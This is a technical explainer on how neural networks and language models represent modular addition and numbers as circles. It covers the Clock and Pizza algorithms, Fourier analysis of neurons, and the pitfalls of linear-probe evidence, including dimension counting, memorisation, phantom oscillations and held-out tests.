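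Now add up many neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle. The operand waves turn once as φ goes round, while the output weights turn twice, so their products cancel across the group. The plain difference wave contains no φ at all and cancels too. The sum's wave turns at the same rate as the output weights, so its contributions add up. In the limit of infinitely many neurons the total becomes an integral:

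∫ ReLU[cos(ws/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(s − c)), taken over a full circle of φ.

The result peaks when c equals the sum. A real layer has a finite number of neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve with one rectangle per neuron. In the main network, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues then examined all 151 networks they had trained. In 100 of them, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output weights. In 78 of those 100, the phase-doubling held with R² above 0.9 at every frequency the network used.

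The integral leaves out the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), which is common to all the neurons in the group. With it included, the score for candidate c is proportional to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The group thus says little when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, where the vector sum almost vanishes.

This weakness depends on each neuron having the same phase for a and b. If the phases are φ₁ for a and φ₂ for b, the sum's wave has phase φ₁ + φ₂. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports output phases close to this total in a network with 1,024 neurons and modulus 15. When φ₁ and φ₂ are independent, the factor in a − b has a different phase in every neuron and averages out, leaving only cos(w(a + b − c)). *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that a network built this way, using only simple neurons and a ReLU, gives the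 right answer with probability tending to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues proposed that networks learn modular addition in at least two ways. They call the modulus-113 network's algorithm the Clock, which multiplies coordinates to add angles. In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two operands' points and computes the answer from the midpoint's position. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the region around that line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

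The Clock algorithm predicts an output score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The Pizza algorithm multiplies this score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the gap between the correct answer's score and the others should be smaller when a and b lie far apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers with modulus 59, one with constant attention and one with ordinary learned attention. Their evidence came from the outputs, not from fits to neurons:

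- Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores respond to small changes in a's embedding and in b's. It was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with learned attention. A network with constant attention sees only the two embeddings added together, so near-perfect symmetry is what its architecture would lead one to expect.
- Distance irrelevance runs from 0, when the correct answer's score depends only on a − b, up to 1. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with learned attention.

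They also reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

The result changes when the embedding is left whole. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the scores of a network with constant attention, which should be a clear example of a Pizza. The Clock formula fit better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza formula. The cause is the small doubled wave described earlier, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) and fills in the dips in the Pizza factor. When they kept only the part of the scores that comes from the absolute value in the ReLU, the Pizza formula fit better, by 0.99 to 0.85.

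A network can therefore produce Clock-like scores without implementing the Clock algorithm. This network's scores look as if it had multiplied one operand by the other, which constant attention cannot do.

### The same disc in both networks

*On the geometry and topology of representations* challenges the distinction more directly. The researchers downloaded the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza. They used a two-dimensional DFT to find each neuron's main frequency and grouped the neurons by that frequency. They then ran a principal component analysis on each group's pre-activations to find the directions of greatest variance.

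In both networks, two directions held over 99% of the variance, and the n² pairs filled a disc. This is the shape that simple neurons with equal phases must give, because

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb).

Every neuron in the group is a mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of the vector sum. When the researchers instead trained networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, four directions each held about 25%. Those neurons have independent phases for a and b, and the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a ring.

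The 99% figure has to be read with the plot. Neurons like B would also fill just two directions, but their pairs would all lie on the rim of a circle. Pairs of opposite residues are a simple check because in a disc they fall near the centre.

The researchers then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds and recorded the pair (a, b) at which each neuron was most active. In networks with constant or learned attention, these pairs clustered around the line a = b, as they would if the two phases were equal. The researchers compared the distributions of pairs using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 0.03 between constant and learned attention, and at least 0.17 between either of those and the side-by-side networks.

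They take this to mean that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm. Their re-run of the older measures gives more mixed evidence. By the same statistic, the two kinds of attention differed by 0.21 on distance irrelevance but by 0.78 on gradient symmetricity, a large gap. Neither measure could classify some of the networks correctly, but learned attention clearly does something that constant attention does not.

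The names Clock and Pizza are still in use despite the challenge. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard modular-addition transformer as a Clock, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) and *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* present Clock and Pizza as different solutions.

### Before or after the ReLU

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measurements on opposite sides of the nonlinearity.

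| Work | What the researchers measured | Side of the ReLU | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanda and colleagues | Single neurons | After | A degree-2 polynomial of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance in 433 of 512 neurons |
| Zhong and colleagues | Output scores and their gradients | No neuron fits | Two patterns, depending on attention |
| Yip and colleagues | Single neurons and output weights | Before | One main frequency per neuron, with doubled output phase |
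| *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* | Single neurons | Before | Simple neurons in the first layer, sum terms in later transformer layers |
| *On the geometry and topology of representations* | Groups of neurons with one frequency | Before | A disc with either type of attention |

A degree-2 polynomial of one frequency can include every component in the first four rows of the earlier table (operands, sum, difference and doubled operands). For neuron A after the ReLU, those rows add up to about 99% of the variance, so a perfectly simple neuron would pass the 85% test. Neuron B would fail with a score of 84%, because its doubled sum is a degree-4 term. With a positive bias, it would pass.

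The 433 neurons are thus what one would expect from a layer of simple neurons. A degree-1 fit describes the input to the ReLU and a degree-2 fit describes its output, so the same neuron can satisfy both. The degree-1 fits to first-layer neurons therefore don't contradict the degree-2 fits of 2023, although *On the geometry and topology of representations* presents them as doing so. After the ReLU, a degree-1 fit to neuron A would reach only 74.5%.

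Nanda and colleagues' main claim about the sum also still holds. They examined weighted combinations of all the neurons after the ReLU, along the ten directions that the output weights use. A single wave in a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variance along each direction. A population of simple neurons can produce this result in the way Yip and colleagues describe.

### What attention can add

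One real disagreement remains, about whether the attention heads multiply the operands before the neurons receive them. It arises only for learned attention. With constant attention, or in a plain network like the ones Swaroop trained, each first-layer pre-activation is by construction a function of a plus a function of b. It therefore cannot contain a wave in a + b, and a fit can only show that the two functions are cosines.

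A head with learned attention outputs a weighted average of what it reads from a and from b, and the weights themselves depend on a and b. That does allow products. In the modulus-113 network, Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on a is close to

0.5 + γ(cos(wa + θ) − cos(wb + θ)),

with γ between 0.26 and 0.30 for the four heads. They concluded that two of the heads multiply the operands, one at k = 35 and the other at k = 52. The other two heads read nearly the same thing from each operand with opposite weights, so their products cancel and they merely amplify the operand waves at all five frequencies.

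So at k = 14, 41 and 42 the neurons receive almost only operand waves, even in the network whose algorithm was named the Clock, and the ReLU must create the wave in a + b. At k = 35 and 52 the heads help only a little. With γ = 0.295, a head that maps the residues onto an even circle has about 13% of its output variance in the wave in a + b, and the amplifying heads reduce that share further.

Pairs with a = b show the limit without any experiment. If both operands are 4, a head reads the same point twice (apart from a constant for position), and averaging a point with itself gives the same point, whatever the weights. The heads can apply only linear maps to that point, and no linear map doubles the angle of every point on a circle. Unless the embedding separately contains a wave of frequency 2k, the angle for 4 + 4 cannot be present before the ReLU. A one-layer transformer of this kind therefore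 cannot complete the Clock algorithm in its attention layer. Nanda and colleagues attribute the multiplication to attention and neurons together, so they never claimed that it could.

The later fits are consistent with this. *On the geometry and topology of representations* acknowledges that, with learned attention, some first-layer neurons contain a wave in the sum as well as their operand waves, and describes attention as a weak nonlinearity. Across a wide range of training settings, operand waves alone still fit first-layer neurons best.

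Deeper layers can receive the sum as an input, because an earlier ReLU has already produced it. For transformers with two to four layers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* fits later neurons with waves in a, in b and in a + b together. When the fitted neurons were put back into the network, leaving out either the operand waves or the sum waves reduced accuracy. In plain multilayer networks, operand waves were enough in every layer.

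Researchers also find mixtures outside the small test cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator that learned to draw the answer to a modular sum. At the answer's position, its attention output had both single-operand components and joint components of the two operands. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the outputs of the important attention heads with helices in a, b and a + b together. A slice with b held fixed would merge the a and a + b terms into one peak at each period, so for language models the tester needs to vary both numbers.

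## Fitting a linear probe to the circle

A linear probe is easier to use on language models than a DFT because it doesn't need one value per residue in a fixed order. The tester can fit the probe on any set of prompts, provided they know the right number for each.

### The procedure

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a variable, such as the operand a or the sum a + b.
2. Run the prompts and store the activations at that layer and position, one row per prompt.
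3. Compute two targets for each row, cos(2πr/T) and sin(2πr/T). (Here r can be the whole number instead of its residue, because adding T doesn't change the angle.)
4. On a training portion of the rows, fit one weighted sum plus a constant to each target.
5. Compute R² for each target on the remaining rows.
6. Repeat for other periods and plot R² against T.

The token and layer chosen in the first step limit what the probe can find. A language model processes tokens from left to right, so in the prompt "a+b=" the activations at the token for a cannot depend on b. A probe for the sum therefore has to use a later token, usually the final one. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found waves in the sum from about layer 15, where information about the operands reaches the final token.

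Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training rows. If there are thousands of columns and many are nearly identical, those weights can become huge and unstable. Ridge regression avoids this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The tester should set the penalty's strength using only the training rows. R² can be negative on test rows, which means the probe did worse than guessing the mean. Holding out whole residues, not just prompts, makes the test stricter.

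### Why both targets are needed

If every neuron is a multiple of the same cosine, the activations lie on a line instead of a circle, and the sine probe scores 0. But if the shared wave is shifted by 45°, both probes score 0.5, as they can for a noisy circle. Rotating the targets by 45° distinguishes the two cases. The line then scores 1 on one target and 0 on the other, while a circle with equal noise in all directions still scores about 0.5 on both.

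At some periods a target carries no information:

- **T = 1.** Every whole number has the same angle, so both targets are constant. Their variance is zero and R² is undefined.
- **T = 2.** The cosine alternates between 1 and −1, but the sine is zero for every whole number. Only the cosine has an R².

Software may not flag either case. In floating-point arithmetic, sin(πr) often comes out as about 10⁻¹⁵ instead of zero, so the code divides by a tiny number and returns a meaningless score. Feucht and colleagues plot the average of the sine and cosine scores from T = 2 upwards, but at T = 2 the average is meaningful only if it leaves out the sine. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted includes the same sine, so only eight of its nine component functions vary.

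Very long periods cause a different problem. Over the numbers 0 to 99, a wave of period 400 completes only a quarter of a turn, so its sine and cosine are both nearly straight lines. A single neuron that rises steadily with the number would score R² = 0.96 on both targets. The range of numbers should therefore cover at least one full period, and preferably several.

### A readout worked by hand

Let w = 2π/T, and suppose a layer has m neurons with the values cos(wr + φᵢ), where the phases φᵢ are evenly spaced around the circle. The weights (2/m)cos φᵢ recover the cosine exactly. Expanding each neuron with the angle-sum identity gives

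(2/m) Σ cos φᵢ · (cos wr cos φᵢ − sin wr sin φᵢ).

With three or more evenly spaced phases, the squares cos² φᵢ add up to m/2 and the products cos φᵢ sin φᵢ add up to zero, so the total is cos wr. The weights −(2/m)sin φᵢ give sin wr in the same way.

On the 12-hour clock, 2 o'clock is at an angle of 60°. At that angle, three neurons with phases 0°, 120° and 240° have the values 0.5, −1 and 0.5.

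| Neuron | Value at 2 o'clock | Weight for cosine | Weight for sine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 120° | −1 | −0.333 | −0.577 |
| 240° | 0.5 | −0.333 | 0.577 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The result, (0.5, 0.87), is the position of 2 o'clock. The same six weights work for every other hour.

This readout can still be exact when the neurons use a ReLU. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, subtracting one neuron from another whose phase differs by 180° restores the full cosine. Four ReLU neurons with phases 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° are therefore enough for R² = 1 on both targets, although each has only about 84% of its variance at the main frequency when the modulus is large.

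### Decoding and encoding

As neurons A, B and C on the clock showed, a probe can score 1 on a wave that makes up very little of the activity. The same can happen when the rest of the activity has nothing to do with the residue. Suppose neuron 1 has the value cos(wr) + 10z and neuron 2 has the value z, where z has variance 1 and is some other property of the prompt. Then

x₁ − 10x₂ = cos(wr),

and the cosine probe scores R² = 1. Yet the wave has a variance of 0.5, out of a total of 101.5 for the two neurons, or about 0.5%.

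The reverse regression, which predicts each neuron from the cosine and sine, reveals this. The cosine and sine explain 0.5% of the variance in neuron 1 and none in neuron 2.

| | Decoding (the probe) | Encoding (the reverse regression) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts | Cosine and sine | Each neuron |
| From | All the neurons | Cosine and sine |
| Question answered | Can a linear readout recover the angle? | How much of the activity does the angle explain? |
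| R² in the example | 1 for the cosine | 0.005 over both neurons |

Averaging the activations over prompts with the same residue changes the encoding score. With enough prompts, z averages out, and the cosine explains nearly all the remaining variation in neuron 1. So a circle that is clear in a plot of averages may account for only a small part of the variation in the original activations.

The probe's weights also don't reliably show where the wave is. In the example, neuron 2 has a weight of −10 and neuron 1 a weight of 1, although only neuron 1 contains the wave. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates when deciding which tissue to remove. *Spatiotemporal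 Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that decoders often put weight on sources with no relevant signal to cancel correlated noise.

The usual correction is the Haufe transformation, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data and divides by the variance of the target. For the two neurons, the calculation is

- neuron 1: (100.5 × 1 − 10 × 10)/0.5 = 1
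- neuron 2: (10 × 1 − 1 × 10)/0.5 = 0

which puts the wave in neuron 1 alone.

A probe can also miss small waves because of regularization or dimension reduction. In the example, adding a ridge penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error lowers R² from 1 to 0.55. Keeping only the direction of greatest variance, a common way to reduce the data's dimension, instead lowers R² to 0.005.

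For months, weekdays and hours, Feucht and colleagues reduced the activations to five principal components before fitting the probes, a method that suits small datasets. They found each concept's own circle at its input token throughout the layers. At the final token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, even though the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18. This negative result does not rule out a low-variance circle outside the five components, which the probes would have missed.

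Kantamneni and Tegmark used an encoding fit for their helix. They reduced the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 to 100 principal components, then predicted those components from the number itself and its sines and cosines at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With so few predictors, the fit can match little noise, whereas a probe using all 100 components could fit any target for those 100 numbers.

### Three kinds of probe

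Researchers use at least three linear readouts to look for residues, and a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on another.

| Probe | Output | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sine-cosine regression | Two numbers | The predicted point is close to the target point |
| Two-dimensional circular classifier | An angle | The nearest anchor on the circle is the right residue |
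| One output per residue | T scores | The right residue has the highest score |

Regression penalises errors in radius as well as angle. Suppose the circle's radius is 0.5 for half the prompts and 1.5 for the rest, independently of the residue. A circular classifier makes no mistakes because every angle is correct, but the regression's R² is only 0.8.

Fu and colleagues trained circular classifiers on number embeddings. Their classifier projects each embedding onto a plane and compares the projection's direction with evenly spaced anchors, one for each of the T residues. These comparisons are linear in the embedding, so a larger linear classifier with one output per residue could learn the same rule. The circular classifier can't learn every rule the larger one can, because the larger one can use up to T − 1 dimensions and works with the residues in any order. For example, the larger classifier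 would do just as well if each residue had its own neuron.

Fu and colleagues found that in a transformer trained from scratch on nine-digit addition, the circular classifier got the residue modulo 10 right for 84% of the test numbers, while the classifier with ten outputs was nearly perfect. Neighbouring digits are only 36° apart in a single plane, but the classifier with ten outputs can also use waves of periods 5 and 2, which help to separate them. In a model trained on three-digit addition, the circular classifier was right for 11% of the test numbers, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

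Fu and colleagues also tried nonlinear probes, including a small neural network with 64 hidden units. Success with a nonlinear probe is weaker evidence about the original model, because a flexible enough probe could compute a number's residue itself, given only the number's size.

### A sweep over periods in Llama-3.1-8B

Feucht and colleagues applied sine-cosine regression to addition prompts of the form "a+b=", with a and b running from 1 to 199. That makes 39,601 possible prompts, with sums from 2 to 398. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at the final token. They trained each sine and cosine probe, for periods 1 to 150, for 500 passes with the Adam optimiser (a form of gradient descent) at a learning rate of 0.001.

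R² was high at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. At longer periods the signal was still strong but more diffuse. The researchers also kept periods 50 and 100, partly because they scored well and partly because they fit a decimal number system.

With this range of sums, the signal should be blurred at long periods. If the activations contained a perfect circle of period 100 and nothing else, a probe for period 110 would still score R² of about 0.80, and a probe for period 90 about 0.72, because the waves don't move far enough out of phase over fewer than 400 numbers. For a circle of period 10, a probe for period 11 would score almost exactly zero. High scores around 100 therefore can't establish that the period is exactly 100. A wider range of operands would sharpen the peak.

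The fitted directions were almost all at right angles, so the model keeps the different periods largely separate. The exception was the sine and cosine at period 20, which had a cosine similarity of −0.21. When the researchers applied the addition probes without retraining to prompts about hours, months and weekdays, the outputs again formed decimal circles. This is better evidence than a good score on more addition prompts, because the wording and the answers are different. The same directions can also be used to steer the model's answers.

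### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, fitted a separate circle to each digit. They were trying to explain why most of Llama 3 8B's errors when adding seven numbers were multiples of 10 or 100, as if the model had got one digit wrong and the others right.

They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000, trained the probes on 1,800 of them and tested on the other 200. For each digit d in base b, they used regression to fit a probe to cos(2πd/b) and sin(2πd/b). The angle given by the probe's two outputs determined the predicted digit. They counted a number as correct only if every digit was right.

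| Base | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 2000 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The averages cover layers 3 and above, because the models need a few layers to combine the tokens of a number that spans several. Base 10 worked best in both models, even though Llama has a single token for each number up to 999 and Mistral has one token per digit. The probes also worked to some extent on numbers written as words. For "zero" to "fifty", accuracy in Llama peaked at 68.6%, at layer 14.

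Accuracies in different bases are not directly comparable, because numbers have more digits to get right in smaller bases. Numbers up to 2,000 need eleven binary digits but only four decimal ones. If errors in different digits were independent, an accuracy of 0.16 in base 2 would mean about 85% per digit, and 0.91 in base 10 would mean about 98%. Per-digit accuracy is still higher in base 10, but the model's activations clearly contain information about the binary digits.

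The near-zero score in base 2000 is also weaker evidence against a circle than it seems. In that base the whole number is a single digit, and neighbouring numbers are 0.18° apart. A probe with R² = 0.99 on both targets would typically miss the angle by about 4°. It would almost never confuse two decimal digits, but it would identify the right number out of 2,000 less than 2% of the time. The activations could therefore contain a fairly accurate circle for the whole number and still fail this test.

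Levy and Geva found "linear" probes less effective than their circular ones. Both kinds are linear maps from the activations and differ only in the target. A straight-line target suits a circle badly because it puts 0 and 9, which are neighbors on the circle, at opposite ends. The best linear prediction of a digit's value from a perfect circle of ten digits has an R² of only 0.63.

A digit circle and a Fourier circle are the same for the units digit, since both have period 10. For the tens digit they differ slightly. The target for the tens digit stays fixed from 20 to 29 and then jumps by 36°, while a wave of period 100 advances by 3.6° with every number. The smooth wave would still fit the stepped target with R² = 0.97 and, without noise, give the correct tens digit for every number. Levy and Geva's accuracies are therefore as consistent with the smooth period-100 circles that Feucht and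 colleagues looked for as with stepped ones. Where the errors fall could distinguish the two. On a smooth circle, numbers ending in 0 or 9 are only 1.8° from a boundary between tens digits, so most errors caused by noise should occur there.

Levy and Geva also tested whether changing a circle changes the model's output. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts of the form "x+0=" and, at layer 3, reversed the activations along one digit's two probe directions. This moves the digit half a turn round its circle, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds and units digits and 10% for the tens. Around half of the answers were close, for example with the changed digit off by one. A comparable edit along a straight-line representation of the number succeeded in less than 1% of cases, and replacing the number at random would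 succeed in 0.1%.

These edits had an effect far above chance, but they usually failed to produce the intended number. Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed components by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. That pushes the activations well outside their normal range. They suggest that the model may hold other representations of the same number, or that some of the information may have moved on before layer 3.

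## Near-perfect fits that any representation would give

A linear probe can find a perfect circle in activations that contain no circle if the activations have enough columns for the number of residues. Language models usually have more than enough, with thousands of columns per layer.

### Counting dimensions

Suppose the modulus is 3 and a layer has two neurons. Each residue gives one point in the plane, and the three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line. A probe with two linear outputs can stretch, slant and shift any triangle into any other, including an equilateral one, which is the shape formed by three residues evenly spaced on a circle. With four residues and three neurons, the points form a tetrahedron, and a probe can flatten it into a square with the corners in any order.

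The general proof is short. Let x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ be the activation vectors of the n residues, in d dimensions, and let y₀, …, yₙ₋₁ be any targets at all. The probe needs weights w and a constant c such that

w · xᵣ + c = yᵣ for every r.

Subtracting the equation for residue 0 from the others removes the constant and leaves n − 1 conditions:

w · (xᵣ − x₀) = yᵣ − y₀.

If the n − 1 difference vectors are linearly independent, some w satisfies all the conditions, and setting c = y₀ − w · x₀ fits residue 0. The vectors can be independent only if d ≥ n − 1. When d is that large, vectors in general position (without accidental alignments) are independent, and random vectors are in general position with probability 1.

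This argument doesn't depend on the targets, so the same activations give R² = 1 for the cosine and sine at k = 1, at every other frequency, and for any set of control labels.

The modulus-113 network embeds each operand in 128 dimensions, and 112 are enough for a linear probe to read all 56 circles perfectly. A probe can therefore do so even before training, when the embedding consists of 113 random vectors.

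A linear probe can read cos(2πkr/113) exactly from the one-hot input, for any frequency k, by using that value as its weight on column r. *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’*, a comment on the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, emphasises how much one-hot encoding has already changed the problem. The encoding marks a number by its position instead of its size, so each input is a function on the 113 residues. Adding two residues then corresponds to convolving their functions, and the Fourier transform is the change of basis that turns convolution into pointwise multiplication.

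The cosines and sines of an operand are thus just another set of coordinates for the input, so recovering them from the embedding with a probe doesn't reveal anything the network learned. The network learned to concentrate the embedding's power in six frequencies, but an unregularised probe can't detect this because it can amplify the weakest wave as easily as the strongest.

The sum of the operands is better protected. Over all 12,769 pairs, the cosine of the sum's angle averages to zero for each fixed a and for each fixed b. No function of a plus a function of b can predict it, so a probe on the two embeddings scores 0 however many dimensions they have. Adding a layer of 512 ReLU neurons with independent random weights for a and b raises the expected R² only to between 0.02 and 0.04. (There are 112² = 12,544 independent patterns that depend on a and b jointly. The neurons span between 288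 and 512 of them, and random weights favour none.)

If the tester averages each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum, the table shrinks to 113 rows and 512 columns, and a linear probe can again fit every circle perfectly.

### What noise scores in fewer dimensions

With fewer dimensions than residues, a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed, but noise can still give a high R². Suppose the d columns contain independent Gaussian noise, with one value for each of N distinct points. Once the means are removed, any target is a vector in a space of N − 1 dimensions, and the columns span a random d-dimensional subspace of it. On average, this subspace captures a fraction d/(N − 1) of the target's variance, which is the expected R² on the training data.

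| Concept | Distinct values N | Noise R² in 2 dimensions | Noise R² in 5 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Months | 12 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Hours | 24 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Feucht and colleagues kept five principal components when they looked for circles of weekdays, months and hours. The scores also vary a lot between draws. For months in five dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.2, so noise would sometimes score 0.7.

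The right value of N depends on what the five components respond to. Feucht and colleagues used 98 weekday prompts, one for each combination of seven days and fourteen offsets. If the components respond only to the day, those 98 rows contain seven distinct points, and the baseline is 0.83. If each prompt adds independent noise, the baseline is 5/97, or 0.05. Real activations fall in between, so a high R² for weekdays is weak evidence by itself. This problem doesn't affect the failure to find a circle for the answer at layer 18, because chance fits can only raise a training score.

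### Many prompts, few sums

A large number of prompts doesn't guarantee a large N. The 39,601 possible prompts in the Llama-3.1-8B addition sweep, for example, have only 397 different sums. If the activations at the final token depended only on the sum, the 4,096 columns could fit every period exactly, even if each sum had an arbitrary vector.

The usual safeguard, a random split into training and test prompts, does not catch a probe that has merely memorised a vector for each sum. Each sum has about 100 prompts on average, so if a random fifth of all prompts (about 7,920) is held out, fewer than one of these is expected to have a sum that never occurs in training. The training set also contains many of the test prompts with the operands swapped, such as 25+17 for 17+25. Splitting by sum instead of by prompt removes both kinds of overlap.

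Feucht and colleagues do not mention holding out any sums when they describe how they trained their addition probes. However, R² was much higher at some periods than at others, and the probes also worked on prompts about months and hours, both of which are evidence against memorisation.

### Slow waves and number lines

As the period-400 example showed, a number line can pass a test for a circle if the tester chooses a long period. Over half a period, a cosine falls steadily from 1 to −1, and a straight line predicts it with R² = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986. The sine rises and then falls over the same range, so a straight line predicts it with R² = 0. But number lines inside networks are rarely straight, and adding the square of the number as a second input column raises the sine's R² to 0.997.

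The next table shows how far this imitation goes over a long range of numbers.

| Cycles in the range | Line only: cosine | Line only: sine | Line, square and cube: cosine | Line, square and cube: sine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½ | 0.99 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Three smooth columns are enough to fit one full turn of a circle but not two, and each further cycle would take roughly two or three more columns. A test that covers several cycles is therefore much less likely to mistake smooth columns for a circle than a test that covers one. Period 100 completes about four cycles over the sums up to 398, so a simple number line is unlikely to explain the signal that Feucht and colleagues found at that period. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to the numbers 0 to 99, where period 100 completes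 just one cycle, so a bend in the number line could explain that component.

The tester can compute this baseline without the network by regressing the cosine and sine on the number, its square, its cube and its logarithm. The logarithm is included because language models may represent size on a compressed scale. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes ridge probes trained to predict a number's logarithm from the hidden state at its last token.

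### Phantom oscillations

Principal component analysis can produce waves from data that merely change smoothly. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for a random walk. Each step adds a fresh random vector to the previous position, so neighbouring positions are similar but nothing repeats. When the walk is long and has many more dimensions than steps, its position along the kth principal component is a cosine that completes k/2 cycles over the walk. The first component holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%, with shares falling as 1/k². A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these curves.

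Suppose a model's activations for successive numbers followed such a walk, and a tester kept the first five components before fitting sine and cosine probes. These are the scores for a long walk:

| Cycles in the range | Cosine R² | Sine R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.61 |

The tester would report two nearly perfect circles in a random walk.

Neuroscientists know this problem well. Shinn (2023) calls such waves phantom oscillations, and Dyer and Kording (2023) comment on that paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. The waves can come from smoothness in time or space, or from small shifts between otherwise identical signals. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example of such shifts, in which many neurons respond with the same bell-shaped bump at slightly different times. Although there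 is only one signal, the analysis also produces a component shaped like the bump's slope. Plotting the bump against its slope gives a closed loop, which is easily mistaken for a circle. Neurons in a language model that respond to numbers of about the same size, with slightly different centres, could produce the same loop.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues faced this objection in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024). They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons, and found a helix in the leading principal components of the embeddings. They argued that the helix was real because the network kept most of its accuracy when they removed all but a few leading components from its activations, and because the components had more structure than noise would produce, including a split between even and odd numbers.

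The accuracy argument is the weaker of the two. It shows that the leading components contain information the network needs, but a smooth number line would pass the same test, because binding energy, one of the main quantities the network predicts, depends largely on the total number of protons and neutrons. The even-odd split is much harder to explain this way, since a smooth number line cannot produce a pattern that reverses at every step.

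The frequencies and variances of the components can also help distinguish a circle from a random walk. In a random walk, each component has its own frequency, and the slower ones have more variance. Plotting the first two against each other gives an arch instead of a ring. An evenly sampled circle needs two components that have the same frequency and about the same variance, and are a quarter of a cycle apart.

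### Held-out residues

Testing the probe on residues held out of training rules out memorisation. If each of 113 residues is represented by a random vector in 128 dimensions, a probe trained on 90 of them has a training R² of 1 at every frequency. If the probe uses the smallest weights that fit exactly, its expected R² on the other 23 is about −2.4, much worse than guessing the mean.

For ordinary numbers, holding out numbers is not the same as holding out residues. If the tester trains on 17 and 27 and tests on 37, the probe has already seen the last digit 7. A good score shows that the readout of the last digit carries over to new numbers, but not that the digits lie on a circle. To test the circle at period 10, the tester has to leave out every number ending in 7, and then repeat this for the other digits. If the model had a separate neuron for each last digit, the probe would score 1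 on new numbers and −0.23 on new digits. (The score is below zero because the mean of the other nine points lies slightly on the opposite side of the circle from the missing one.)

This test doesn't work on a classifier with one output per residue, because training never properly sets the weights for the missing residue's output. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by building sine waves into the classifier. Each feature the probe extracts has one wave with a learned frequency, amplitude and phase, and together the waves determine the scores for all 1,000 possible numbers. A number missing from training therefore still gets a sensible score. The paper uses different numbers for training, validation and testing, so a probe can't identify the test numbers by memorising the training ones. The activations come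 from ordinary sentences about topics such as cooking and medicine. Across the layers of six models, this probe and an earlier sinusoidal one identified the number more than 80% of the time in all but two cases.

Smooth activations can still pass if the held-out values are scattered, because the probe can interpolate between neighbours. For long periods in ordinary numbers, a better test is to hold out an unbroken stretch that covers at least one full cycle, which a random walk fails.

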